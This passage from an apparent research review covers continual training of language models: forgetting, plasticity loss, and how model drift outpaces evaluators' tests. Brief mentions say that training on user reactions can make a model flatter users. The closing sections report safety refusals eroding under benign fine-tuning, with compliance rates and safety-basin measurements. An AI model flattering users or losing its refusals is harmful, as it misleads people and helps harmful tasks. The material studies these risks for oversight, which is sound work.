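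How quickly user reactions can change a chat assistant depends heavily on how many people use it. Meta trained its reward model on 100,000 hearts, which would take about 100 million replies to collect at one heart per thousand replies. BlenderBot's website produced fewer than 3 million replies in three and a half months. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users when OpenAI released the April update, so it could probably produce 100 million replies within days. For a company with that many users, checking the new model may well be the slowest step, and it is also the easiest to cut short.

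Training on user reactions probably changes a model's propensities faster than its capabilities, because the model can already produce the behaviour that users reward. A Llama model can write a cheerful goodbye or praise a bad plan before this training, and RL only has to make it do so more often. Teaching it to solve harder problems requires a signal that depends on whether the solution is right, and a user's heart reaction is weak evidence of that.

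## Does learning new material erase what a model could already do?

Training on new material can erase some of a model's earlier skills and knowledge, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. With gentle enough training settings, models of 7 or 8 billion parameters can now learn one or two new skills with little or no measurable loss. Individual facts are harder to retain. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on twenty facts one by one could then answer only about half of the questions on the earlier facts, even with the best method tested.

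### How one task overwrites another

Suppose a network has only two weights, *w* and *v*, both starting at 0. On task A its output is *w*, and the right output is 1. On task B its output is *w* + *v*, and the right output is −1. Training on A sets *w* to 1. Training on B then has to bring *w* + *v* down from 1 to −1, and because both weights affect the sum equally, gradient descent lowers each of them by 1. This leaves *w* = 0 and *v* = −1, so the network gets B right, but its output on A has fallen from 1 to 0.

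The weights *w* = 1 and *v* = −2 would have solved both tasks. Training on B alone doesn't find them, because B's loss doesn't depend on how well the network does A. If the training data had included both tasks, the examples from A would have pushed *w* up, the examples from B would have pushed it down, and *v* would have changed to make up the difference.

Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen demonstrated the effect in 1989 with a small network that learned to add 1 to other digits and lost that skill while learning to add 2, and Roger Ratcliff reported similar losses in 1990. (Plasticity loss, in which a network gets worse at learning anything new, is a separate problem.)

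### Following invented facts through later updates

*Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (O'Neill, 2026) trains 247 made-up facts into Qwen3-4B. One of them is that a metal named zorvathine melts when it is cooled below −10 °C. Most of the facts contradict what anyone would expect, so the model can't guess them from general knowledge. Some questions only ask for the fact, while others require using it, such as whether a solid zorvathine container could hold liquid nitrogen (it couldn't, because the cold would melt it). Before this training, the model got 1% to 7% of the questions right, depending on the type of question, and 75% to 99% with the fact in its prompt.

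O'Neill graded every answer twice. The strict grade requires the conclusion that the question asks for. The lenient grade also accepts a fact from which the conclusion follows, such as "zorvathine melts below −10 °C" in reply to the container question. The gap between the grades measures how often the model can recite a fact but not use it. The gap was 27.4 points after training on the bare sentence and 5.4 points after training on 24 varied prompts that asked the model to recall or rephrase the fact. None of those prompts contained a worked conclusion, so varied wording alone made the fact much more usable.

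O'Neill then trained the model on twenty facts one at a time, merging a LoRA add-on into the weights after each. When trained on bare sentences, the model answered 65% of questions about a fact correctly before later facts were added, but only 1% of questions about earlier facts after the twentieth was added. With "study" training, which uses paraphrases, questions with answers and worked implications, it still answered 46% of questions about earlier facts correctly at that point. On a second set of facts, accuracy with study training fell from 72% just after each fact was added to between 25% and 28% after a hundred, where it levelled off.

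A further experiment suggests that the results are not explained by study training storing facts more firmly. O'Neill stored 24 facts by each method, followed them with ten writes by each method, and counted only questions the model had answered correctly at the start.

| Method used for the later writes | Earlier facts stored as bare sentences | Earlier facts stored by study training |
|---|---|---|
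| Bare sentences | 9.0% still right | 7.8% still right |
| Study training | 47.8% still right | 44.2% still right |

Whether the model kept the earlier facts depended on how much damage the later writes did, and hardly at all on how it had learned those facts. Some of that damage was general. After later writes with bare sentences, the model was also 45.5 points worse at using facts placed in its prompt.

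The forgotten facts were still partly in the weights. Writing a fact into the model raises the log probability it assigns to the fact's sentence, and 57% to 67% of that increase remained even for facts the model later got wrong on every question. When the facts were written as bare sentences, 70% of the wrong answers contained the newest fact, because the model had learned to answer questions of this kind with whatever it had learned last.

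The model had trouble combining facts stored in its weights, even when few updates had followed. On questions that needed two new facts, it scored 32% when both were in its weights and 91% when both were in its prompt. Retrieval is therefore still the safer choice for a product that must keep track of many changing facts.

### SEAL: a model that writes its own training data

In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) had a model produce this kind of varied material for itself. In their method, SEAL, the model reads a passage and writes a "self-edit", usually a list of things that follow from the passage. The software uses the self-edit to fine-tune a LoRA add-on, then tests the updated model with questions about the passage without showing it the text. The model writes several self-edits for each passage, and further training makes it more likely to write the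 kind that led to the best answers.

They tested SEAL on Qwen2.5-7B with passages from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark. The table gives accuracy without the passage in the prompt.

| Training material | One passage at a time | 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| The passage and the model's own implications, before SEAL training | 39.7% | 41.0% |
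| The passage and implications written by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| SEAL | 47.0% | 43.8% |

Training on the raw passage taught the model almost nothing, much as training on bare sentences did little to help with O'Neill's harder questions. Learning to write better self-edits added 7.3 points when the model learned a single passage, but only 2.8 when it learned 200 passages together.

SEAL can also choose the settings for test-time training on ARC puzzles. After SEAL training, 29 of a 1-billion-parameter model's 40 self-edits (72.5%) led to a correct answer, compared with 8 of 40 (20%) before. Zweiger and colleagues tested it on eight puzzles they had picked because the model could solve them with good settings. With settings chosen by people, the model solved all eight.

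As SEAL made one edit after another, accuracy on the earlier passages declined gradually but didn't collapse. Its training hadn't rewarded the model for preserving what it already knew. A follow-up, *STABLE* (2025), adds a check that rejects an edit or scales it down if it would cause too much forgetting.

### Why reinforcement learning may forget less

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to copy demonstrations that somebody else wrote, whereas RL trains it on answers it produced itself. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, argue that this is why RL forgets less. Their explanation uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far a model's outputs have moved from the original's:

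KL = Σ π₀(*y*) ln [π₀(*y*) / π(*y*)]

Here π₀(*y*) is the original model's probability of giving answer *y*, π(*y*) is the trained model's, and the sum covers all possible answers. The result is 0 if the probabilities haven't changed, and is large when answers the original model often gave have become rare.

Suppose a question has two right answers, X and Y, and one wrong answer, Z. RL rewards X and Y equally, so in the simplest case their probabilities grow by the same factor. The demonstrations happen to use only Y.

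| | X (right) | Y (right) | Z (wrong) | KL from the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 40% | 20% | 40% | 0 |
| After RL | 64% | 32% | 4% | 0.64 |
| After fine-tuning on demonstrations | 2% | 94% | 4% | 1.81 |

Both trained models are right 96% of the time, but fine-tuning has changed the outputs much more. It has almost eliminated X, although nothing was wrong with X.

Shenfeld and colleagues used reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning to train a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot-control model on picking up a can. They tried many settings for each method and compared the best trade-offs between learning the new skill and keeping old ones. As the new skill improved, scores on older tasks hardly changed with reinforcement learning but fell with supervised fine-tuning. The KL divergence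 between the original and trained models, measured on the new task, accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models. It accounted for 96% in a small image network that the researchers could train many more times, where the size of the change in the weights accounted for at most 58%.

Training methods other than RL could also limit forgetting. In the image network, fine-tuning on labels chosen to minimize KL caused even less forgetting than RL. On the chemistry task, a simpler method that trained only on the model's own correct answers did about as well as full RL. Training on answers from outside the model caused more forgetting, whether or not the data included wrong answers to avoid.

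### How the claim has held up

The finding that fine-tuning causes more forgetting than RL has held up fairly well. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reached it independently, and *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) found the same in the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model that Shenfeld and colleagues had used. The 2026 paper also reports that RL left more of the model's internal circuits intact, but that the model learned the new task more slowly with RL.

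But careful tuning can remove much of the difference. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) reran two earlier comparisons with lower learning rates and smaller batches. On a tool-use task, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 1.0 point lower than with the most aggressive settings, about one question on the 97-question test, but kept 9.3 points more of its general ability. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model matched RL's score on its new task with essentially no loss on other tasks. Shenfeld and colleagues had also tried many settings, but no learning rate below 0.00001 for their language models, so they may have missed some of the gentlest settings.

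RL may cause more forgetting than the early studies suggested. In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out that those studies often used old or narrow tasks, which the model may have partly known already. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model that handles images and text on five recent tasks in a row, including medical images, navigation and financial charts. By the end, accuracy on the first four tasks had fallen by an average of 28 points with fine-tuning. The drop was smaller with RL but still substantial, at 18 points with a recent method called GSPO and 14 with GRPO.

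Luo and colleagues think the problem is where KL is measured. A model can stay close to the original on the new task's questions and still drift on the old ones, and only drift on the old ones is forgetting. O'Neill's results also suggest that KL is a useful warning sign but not the whole cause. Across twelve ways of writing facts, loss of general ability closely tracked KL on unrelated text (a rank correlation of 0.83). But penalizing movement away from the latest version of the model prevented most of the loss without reducing KL from the original much.

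How much a model forgets also depends on the demonstrations it is trained on. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) traces much of the forgetting to tokens where the model confidently predicted one continuation and the demonstration had another. Ignoring those tokens during training nearly eliminated the forgetting. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), demonstrations from a large Qwen model caused much broader forgetting in a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model than in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, which probably already wrote in a similar way. Even correct demonstrations can do harm, because the model also learns their style. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) shows mathematically, for a very simple classifier, that fitting a style can shift the boundary between right and wrong answers.

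RL that only reinforces answers the model already produces will disturb little of what the model could already do, but it also can't teach a fact the model would never guess. When O'Neill tried to teach the invented facts with GRPO, the model never produced the surprising answers, so it received almost no reward and didn't learn them.

### Which remedies work, and by how much

Replay mixes old examples into the new training data. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) analyses a simplified case in which old and new behaviour split a fixed total probability. In that case, fine-tuning gives the old behaviour a probability equal to its share of the training data, so 10% old examples leave it with a 10% probability. Real prompts usually indicate which task is wanted, so a small share of old examples may preserve more of the old behaviour than in the simplified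 case.

After every twenty writes, O'Neill retrained a fresh copy of the original model on all the facts so far, a form of replay. This protected general ability but didn't help the model answer questions about earlier facts. That is puzzling, because a model trained on 100 or 200 facts at once could answer 62% to 72% of questions about them, though the questions in that test were different.

LoRA trains fewer parameters than full fine-tuning, which limits forgetting but often limits learning too. Sparse memory updates change only the memory slots most relevant to the new fact. They require a model with a large table of these slots, of which each token uses only a few. In one comparison, training on new facts cut a model's score on older general-knowledge questions by 89% with full fine-tuning, 71% with LoRA and 11% with sparse updates. The sparse updates taught the new facts just as well.

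In context distillation, a form of self-distillation, a "student" copy of the model learns to match a "teacher" copy that has the new material in its prompt. When O'Neill used the latest updated model as the teacher for each new fact, small errors built up with each update. Using the original model, with its weights frozen, as the teacher every time prevented this.

Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026), in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, applied context distillation to whole documents. Their teacher model reads the start of a document before predicting a later sentence, and the student has to predict the same sentence without seeing the start. Two simpler remedies, adding a KL penalty and having the model rephrase the documents, damaged existing capabilities roughly as much as ordinary fine-tuning. The worst losses were in skills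 that developers add after pretraining, such as following instructions and solving maths problems, and safety training also happens at that stage.

The table compares the measured effects. The tests differ, so the sizes are only a rough guide to which remedy is best.

| Remedy | Test | Without the remedy | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of all facts every twenty writes | O'Neill, 100 facts, 4 billion parameters | 28% right on earlier facts | 25% right, but general ability 12 points higher |
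| LoRA | New facts, then older general-knowledge questions | Score fell by 89% | Score fell by 71% |
| Sparse memory updates | New facts, then older general-knowledge questions | Score fell by 89% | Score fell by 11% |
| Distillation from the frozen original | O'Neill, 20 facts, 4 billion parameters | 21% right on earlier facts; general ability down 31 points | 54% right; general ability up 2 points |
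| Distillation from documents | Padmanabhan and colleagues, 7 billion parameters | Maths down by over 25 points | Maths down by less than 5 points |
| Penalty on moving the weights that earlier tasks changed most | Luo and colleagues, five tasks, 4 billion parameters | Earlier tasks down 18 points | Earlier tasks down 3 points |

Luo and colleagues' penalty needs no old data and hardly slowed learning on new tasks. Protecting the same number of randomly chosen weights made almost no difference, so it matters which weights are protected.

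### How much a model can add before it loses something

Results are best when a model learns only a few skills. Joshi and colleagues trained a model on science questions and then on tool use. With gentle settings for the second task, it kept both its science skill and its general ability about as well as with self-distillation. With Luo and colleagues' penalty, a model learned five tasks and lost an average of 3 points on the earlier ones. The penalty also gave the best retention of the methods they tried at 2 and 8 billion parameters.

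When a model learns new facts, whether it learns them together or one at a time matters as much as how many there are. When a 4-billion-parameter model learned 200 facts in one batch from a frozen teacher, its general ability changed by between −3 and +1 points. Learning facts one after another caused far more interference. This is a reason for companies to collect new material and train on it together rather than update the weights after every conversation.

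Most of these experiments used models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Shenfeld and colleagues tested fine-tuning at 3, 7 and 14 billion and found the same trade-off at each size, so there is no sign yet that it disappears in larger models. Meta's 70-billion-parameter AI characters had become worse at mathematics and programming by their public launch, though this was not a controlled experiment. Cursor limits any accumulated forgetting by starting its major Composer releases from an outside model. No public study appears to have measured how much a frontier model forgets over a long series of updates.

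## Do models lose the ability to learn, and does that cap how far they change?

Plasticity loss, the decline in a network's ability to learn after long training, can be severe in small networks. The effects measured in language models have so far been small, and they appear later in larger models. Plasticity loss and forgetting limit how much ability one set of weights can accumulate, but the evidence doesn't show that they keep a continually updated model close to the version that evaluators tested. The model's behaviour can still change a lot, and one narrow skill can improve as others decline.

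### How a network stops learning

The usual suspects in plasticity loss are inactive units, growing weights and a loss of variety in the network's internal features.

Many of a network's units, which are among its simplest parts, output max(0, *a*), where *a* is a weighted sum of the unit's inputs. If training pushes *a* below zero for every input to the network, the unit always outputs 0. The gradient for its incoming weights is then also 0, so updates stop changing them and the unit tends to stay inactive.

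The same update changes a large weight by a smaller percentage than a small weight. For example, an update of 0.001 changes a weight of 0.01 by 10%, but a weight of 1 by 0.1%.

The variety of a network's features falls when many units respond to the same inputs. If two units always give the same output, the network has one feature where it used to have two, so it has less to build a new skill from.

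### Image networks and a simulated robot

*Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) is the clearest demonstration that neural networks can lose the ability to learn. Its networks were far smaller than today's language models and started from random weights, with no pretraining.

In the first experiment, a network learned to tell apart two categories of photograph, such as cats and houses, then moved on to another pair, and so on through thousands of pairs. For each pair, it trained on 1,200 images and was tested on 200 others. The pairs didn't get harder, so a falling score meant that the network was learning less well. It classified up to 88% of the test images correctly on the early pairs. By the 2,000th pair, its score was close to or below that of a linear network, which has no hidden layers. These scores are averages over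 30 runs, and the result held at every learning rate shown.

The loss was much smaller in the second experiment. An 18-layer network learned to recognise five categories of image, then ten, and so on up to 100. It kept training on the old categories, so forgetting did not contribute to the loss. At each stage, Dohare and colleagues compared it with a network trained from scratch on the same categories. The continually trained network was more accurate at first, fell behind after 40 categories and finished 5% less accurate.

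The third used a simulated ant-like robot that learned to walk by RL. Even when the floor never changed, its performance rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed. After 20 million steps it was failing every attempt, and most of the network's units had become inactive.

Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, resets the units that the network uses least. After each update, it revises a usefulness score *u* for every unit:

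*u* ← 0.99*u* + 0.01 · |*h*| · Σ|*w*|

Here *h* is the unit's output and the sum covers its outgoing weights, so a unit scores low if its output is near zero or its outgoing weights are small. The software gives the lowest-scoring unit new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero, so the new unit doesn't affect the network's output until training changes those outgoing weights. The new unit would also score zero at first, so the software protects it from another reset for a fixed number of updates. Resets are rare. In the 100-category experiment, a layer of 512 units had about one every 200 updates.

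That was enough to remove the plasticity loss in the 100-category experiment. A penalty on large weights also kept the network learning through 5,000 pairs of photographs, though continual backpropagation did better. By contrast, the Adam optimiser and normalisation made plasticity loss worse, and language models use versions of both.

### What happens in language models

J. Fernando Hernandez-Garcia, who co-wrote the *Nature* paper, later worked at the company Zyphra to look for the same problem in language models. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained eight models of 5 million to 314 million parameters on eight languages in rotation, using 5 billion tokens of each language before moving to the next. At the end of each cycle, they copied each model, trained the copy on Vietnamese, measured how quickly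 its loss fell, and discarded the copy.

At first, practice on other languages helped with Vietnamese. The largest model's score improved by more than 1.5%. In every model the trend eventually reversed, immediately in the two smallest and after the seventh cycle in one with 83 million parameters. The effect was small enough that differences between the languages often hid it, and the researchers had to choose their test points carefully to find the turning point. They fitted a formula for when it arrives:

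*T* = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × *P*^0.8269

*P* is the number of parameters and *T* the number of 5-billion-token blocks of training. A model with ten times as many parameters therefore lasts only about 6.7 times as long. The formula gives 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with 1 billion parameters and 9 trillion for one with 7 billion.

For a model with a trillion parameters, the formula gives a threshold of about 540 trillion tokens. A developer that trained on 5 billion tokens every five hours, in line with what Cursor describes for its live training loop, would take about 60 years to reach it. This estimate applies the formula to a model more than 3,000 times the size of the largest one measured, and RL on user reactions may reduce a network's ability to learn at a different rate from next-token prediction. Still, the estimate gives no reason to expect plasticity loss to halt a large model's updates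 soon.

None of the usual explanations for lost plasticity fit the results. In the 53-million-parameter model, over 95% of the units in one layer became almost inactive. But a 12-million-parameter model lost more plasticity, even though its share of nearly inactive units stopped rising after the fifth cycle. In a third model, the average weight shrank for twelve cycles while learning got worse. Mixing all the languages together from the start didn't prevent the loss either, so the loss doesn't depend on sudden changes of task.

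Ren, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning*, point to the output layer as a source of models' lost ability to learn. Each update starts as an error signal at that layer and must pass through it to reach the rest of the network. Long training weakened the signal that got through, and restoring the layer partly recovered the ability to learn. The loss of this ability was limited in short sequences of fine-tuning on a model with half a billion parameters.

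### Longer pretraining and later fine-tuning

A related problem appears when developers fine-tune heavily pretrained models. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with 1 billion parameters, to follow instructions. Before fine-tuning, the checkpoint pretrained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion. After fine-tuning, it was up to 3% worse at following instructions and about 2% worse on science questions, roughly level with a checkpoint pretrained on only 1.5 trillion. They found no such reversal in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

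Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues count this as plasticity loss, and their formula fits both results. But much of the evidence suggests that a longer-trained model can still learn, but more easily loses what it already knows. When Springer and colleagues added the same amount of random noise to the weights of small models, those with more pretraining lost more of what they knew. When they taught OLMo-1B to handle images, versions with longer pretraining learned the new skill better but did worse on some old ones.

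Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, trace the fragility to sharpness, which measures how steeply the loss rises when the weights move. Suppose the loss near its lowest point is ½*sw*², where *w* is a weight's distance from that point and *s* is the sharpness. One gradient step with learning rate η gives

*w* ← (1 − η*s*)*w*

If η*s* is below 2, *w* shrinks towards zero. If it is above 2, each step overshoots by more than the last. Training can therefore settle only where the sharpness is below about 2/η. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of pretraining, and a tenfold cut lets the weights settle somewhere ten times as sharp. Fine-tuning with a higher learning rate can then push the weights out of that region.

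SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, fits this account well. Fine-tuning did about the same damage to all the checkpoints saved before its developers lowered the learning rate, and much more to those saved after. The evidence is correlational and comes mostly from models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. Falling learning rates are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because in Springer and colleagues' controlled runs, every model's learning rate fell to zero, yet the models trained on more tokens were still more fragile.

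If Rofin and colleagues are right, a long-trained model moves further from its starting point with each update, which increases drift rather than limiting it. *The Butterfly Effect* (2025) also found that longer pretraining can make OLMo less stable when it is fine-tuned on maths problems. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) reduced the damage, though, by moving gradually from the pretraining loss to the fine-tuning loss, and replay helped too.

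### Preserving and restoring the ability to learn

Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each step of training:

new weight = weight after the gradient step − γλ × old weight

where γ is the learning rate and λ sets the strength of the decay. With γ at 0.0004 and λ at the common default of 0.1, a weight loses 0.004% of its size per step. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, a study from Harvard and two other institutes, pretrained models of 0.5 to 4 billion parameters with different values of λ and then fine-tuned them on twelve tasks.

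Models pretrained with stronger decay than the default did better after fine-tuning. On six sets of reasoning questions, the best decay value tried was 1.0 for models pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter and 0.3 for one pretrained on 140. Before fine-tuning, that last model scored 60% on standard benchmarks, against 61% with default decay, but it did better on the reasoning questions afterward. The paper shows the gains only in charts, so their direction is clearer than their size. The direction was the same across 216 further fine-tuning runs with other settings.

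The study complicates the idea that plasticity depends on variety. At a λ of 1.0, models learned better even though some of the matrices that control attention had about half their usual rank, meaning that these matrices used fewer independent patterns. Dohare and colleagues, however, measured variety in the units' activity, which isn't the same thing. The models that learned new tasks best also sometimes forgot more. *Training Language Models That Can Continue to Learn* (2026), a July post for Harvard's Kempner Institute, leaves open whether the benefit extends to much larger models.

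Too much fine-tuning can also make later RL less effective. In *When RL Fails after SFT*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on maths solutions for either 2 or 32 passes through the data. The two versions scored almost the same on MATH-500, 15.2% and 15.8%. But the entropy of their predictions, which measures how evenly a model spreads probability over possible next tokens, was 0.184 after 2 passes and 0.024 after 32. The 32-pass model was nearly certain of each next token, so its attempts at a problem hardly differed. RL therefore had little variation to learn from and improved it much less. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) suggests that RL can cause similar narrowing by itself.

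Liu and colleagues largely repaired the over-trained model by mixing its weights with the original model's, often in equal parts, and resetting the units most responsible for its overconfidence to their original values. RL then worked again, and the model kept much of what it had learned in fine-tuning.

### Why a limit on learning is not a limit on drift

How much total ability a model can accumulate, how far its behaviour can move, and how good it can get at one narrow skill are different questions. The case for a natural limit conflates them. It is that a model loses some of what it knew with each update, and eventually some of its ability to learn, so it can't get far from the version that evaluators tested. As an invented example, suppose a network has 100 points of ability, spread over ten skills, and can never exceed that total. A developer then trains it hard on one skill.

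| | Tested version | After further training |
|---|---|---|
| The trained skill | 10 | 55 |
| Each of the other nine skills | 10 | 5 |
| Total ability | 100 | 100 |
| Sum of all changes, up or down | 0 | 90 |

The total hasn't changed, because forgetting has cancelled every gain. But the trained skill is more than five times as strong, and the evaluators' scores are now wrong for all ten skills. Forgetting accounts for half of the 90 points of change, so it is a form of drift and can't be what prevents drift. If one of the nine weakened skills is following the developer's rules, its decline matters as much as the trained skill's gain.

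Real models can follow this pattern. In *PLATE* (2026), ordinary LoRA training on reasoning examples raised Qwen2.5-7B's maths scores by about 13 points and lowered its instruction-following score by about 16. The paper's own method produced the same maths gain with almost no loss, so the trade-off isn't strict either. Hübotter and colleagues' specialised digit classifiers were a more lopsided case.

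Forgetting does limit a narrow skill that depends on many others. Breaking into a computer system takes programming, reading documentation and keeping to a plan, and a model that loses those abilities will get worse at break-ins however much it practises them. O'Neill's crudest method of adding facts, for example, badly damaged the model's ability to use information in its prompt. But a developer would probably notice such broad damage and change the training, and the gentler methods that prevent the damage also remove the limit on the narrow skill.

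Severe plasticity loss would slow the growth of a narrow skill too, but behaviour can still change greatly as plasticity declines. The simulated robot went from walking to failing every attempt as its network lost plasticity. Small effects can also add up. Ren and colleagues distinguish "collision", where a few updates conflict sharply with what a model knows, from "erosion", where many weak conflicts push its answers in the same direction.

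### How developers escape the limits

These limits apply to one set of weights, and a developer can replace the weights.

The simplest way to restore a model's ability to learn is to go back to an older checkpoint. An earlier checkpoint of OLMo-1B was a better starting point for fine-tuning, and Cursor started two successive major releases of Composer from the same outside model. Going back undoes any forgetting, plasticity loss and drift stored in the weights since the checkpoint. It doesn't undo drift that comes from the training data or the reward. If training on users' reactions made the last version flatter them, training the next version on the same reactions will do the same. The new version may also differ more from its predecessor than it would have after a single small update.

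A developer can instead train a new network from scratch on the old and new data together. Dohare and colleagues call this the most common way to add a substantial amount of new data, though for a large language model it can cost millions of dollars. Liew and Kato (2025), in *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling*, studied when it becomes worthwhile. From more than 450 training runs on models of up to 1 billion parameters, they derived a formula for the loss after a second stage of training:

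*L* = *A* · *D*₁^(−α₁) · *D*₂^(−α₂ + α₃ ln *D*₁) + *E*

*D*₁ and *D*₂ are the numbers of tokens in the first and second stages, *E* is the loss that no amount of training removes, and the other letters are positive constants. More first-stage training gives the second stage a better start but makes each further token less useful. If, for example, it lowers the size of the second-stage exponent from 0.10 to 0.08, doubling the second-stage data removes 5.4% of the remaining loss above *E* instead of 6.7%. Liew and Kato enlarged a half-billion-parameter model to 1 billion parameters and kept training it. It was ahead of a 1-billion-parameter model trained from scratch at first, but the new model eventually overtook it.

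Retraining from scratch removes the limit that forgetting and plasticity loss place on total ability, though cost, data and network size still limit it. Retraining also replaces gradual drift with a single large change, so evaluators can't assume that any result from the old network holds for the new one.

The third way is to distil the old model into a fresh one. The fresh model doesn't inherit the old one's inactive units or oversized weights, so it should learn more easily, although nobody seems to have published a measurement of this in a large language model. It still picks up the old model's behaviour, including any drift, on the kinds of question in its training set. A developer could also train several specialists without trying to prevent forgetting, then distil their best answers into one new model. The specialists' forgetting would then do little to limit what the new model could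 do.

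## Do safety behaviours survive further training on ordinary data?

In most published tests, safety behaviours only partly survive further training. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but later training on harmless material, such as medical questions or programming exercises, can weaken those refusals. Small models became much less safe after three to five rounds of this training, though the best remedies prevented most of the loss. A model that refuses fewer requests gives people more help with harmful tasks even if its abilities haven't changed.

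### Why harmless data weakens refusals

A model's refusals depend on the same weights as its other skills, and it can forget them in the same way if new training doesn't include them. Ordinary training data consists of requests followed by answers, with hardly any refusals, so each update makes answering a little more likely. A harmful question about mixing chemicals resembles chemistry homework, so training on the homework can also make the model more likely to answer the harmful question.

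Refusals may also be easy to lose because safety training changes so little. *SafeAnchor* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) cites evidence that it mostly affects the first few tokens of a reply, teaching the model to open with a phrase such as "I can't help with that". If later training makes a different opening more likely, the model may go on to answer.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a model refuses a harmful request with probability *r*, and each round of ordinary training lowers the log-odds, ln[*r*/(1 − *r*)], by 1. *r* would then fall by more in some rounds than in others.

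| Rounds of training | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds of refusing | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| Chance of refusing | 95% | 88% | 73% | 50% | 27% | 12% |

The first round of training causes a drop of 7 percentage points, and the third causes a drop of 23. A developer who tests the model after only one round could easily conclude that this kind of training is fairly safe.

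Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, showed that fine-tuning on harmless data could weaken the safety behaviours of Llama-2-7B-Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo. They gave the models 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories and had GPT-4 rate the replies for harm. Fine-tuning on common sets of useful instructions made both models less safe, though deliberately harmful examples did more damage. Qi and colleagues suggested that the models may forget some of their safety training, and also that helpfulness and harmlessness conflict, so training a model only to be useful makes it less willing to refuse requests.

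### Losses over several rounds

Two studies from April 2026 followed models through a series of training stages. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on medical questions, then legal tasks, then code, with 5,000 examples of each. Their safety score averages three percentages, which measure how often the model refuses harmful requests, how truthful it is, and how free its answers are from social bias. The score fell from 91.4 before fine-tuning to 78.3 after the medical stage, 61.5 after the legal stage, and 43.6 after code. After two more subjects, finance and science, it was 24.9. The order of the first three subjects made little difference, as the score ended between 40.5 and 44.9 in all six orders.

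The direction of this result is more convincing than its size. Even a fall in refusals from 100% to zero would lower an average of three percentages by only 33 points. The score dropped by 48 in three stages, so truthfulness and freedom from bias would have to have fallen by at least 43 points combined. That would be surprising in a model whose general knowledge barely changed. Elsewhere in the paper, Guo and colleagues use the starting figure of 91.4 as a refusal rate, so the score may be a refusal rate rather than an average.

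In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) used newer models and a simpler measure, the share of harmful requests that the model complied with. They trained each model on general instructions, school maths, medical exam questions and reading comprehension, in that order. Qwen2.5-7B complied with 2.1% of harmful requests before training and an average of 36.7% over the four stages. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 3.2% and 44.2%.

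After training on ordinary data, Qwen3-4B, a model from 2025, complied with 16.6% of harmful requests on average. It complied with only 6.0% when Bach and colleagues chose its training examples more carefully, so the ordinary training must have caused much of the compliance. Qi and colleagues' finding therefore still held for a much newer model.

All these models have between 4 and 8 billion parameters. Larger models may be no more robust. Guo and colleagues cite work by Ji and colleagues in which larger models were more prone to revert towards their pretrained behaviour.

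### Safety basins

Bach and colleagues build on *Navigating the Safety Landscape* (2024), which introduced the idea of a safety basin. To find one, researchers take a model's weights θ, choose a random direction *d*, and test copies of the model with the weights

θ + α*d*

where α is the distance moved. For small values of α, the copies go on refusing harmful requests. Beyond a certain distance, their refusals collapse abruptly. The basin is the region in which they hold.

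A model can therefore move close to the point where its safety behaviours fail with little change in its test results. Suppose refusals hold until the weights have moved 10 units in some direction, and each monthly update moves them 3 units that way. The model passes its safety test after the first three updates and fails after the fourth, although all four updates were the same size.

Evaluators can check how well safety behaviours hold up by testing slightly altered copies of a model as well as the model itself. Bach and colleagues altered Qwen2.5-7B in 100 random directions. Excluding copies that failed completely, the altered copies resisted 78.5% of harmful requests on average. After the model had trained on 3,000 randomly chosen everyday instructions, its altered copies resisted only 57.0%, a drop of about 21 points. The unaltered model's resistance fell by about 11 points, from 97.9%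 to 87.3%.

Guo and colleagues saw a gradual decline in safety instead of a sudden collapse, but the two results don't necessarily conflict. They tested each model once per subject and averaged five runs, which would hide a sudden collapse in the middle of a stage. Training also doesn't push weights in a random direction, so how far weights can move in random directions before safety collapses is only a rough guide to how much training a model can undergo before that happens.

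### What the remedies recovered

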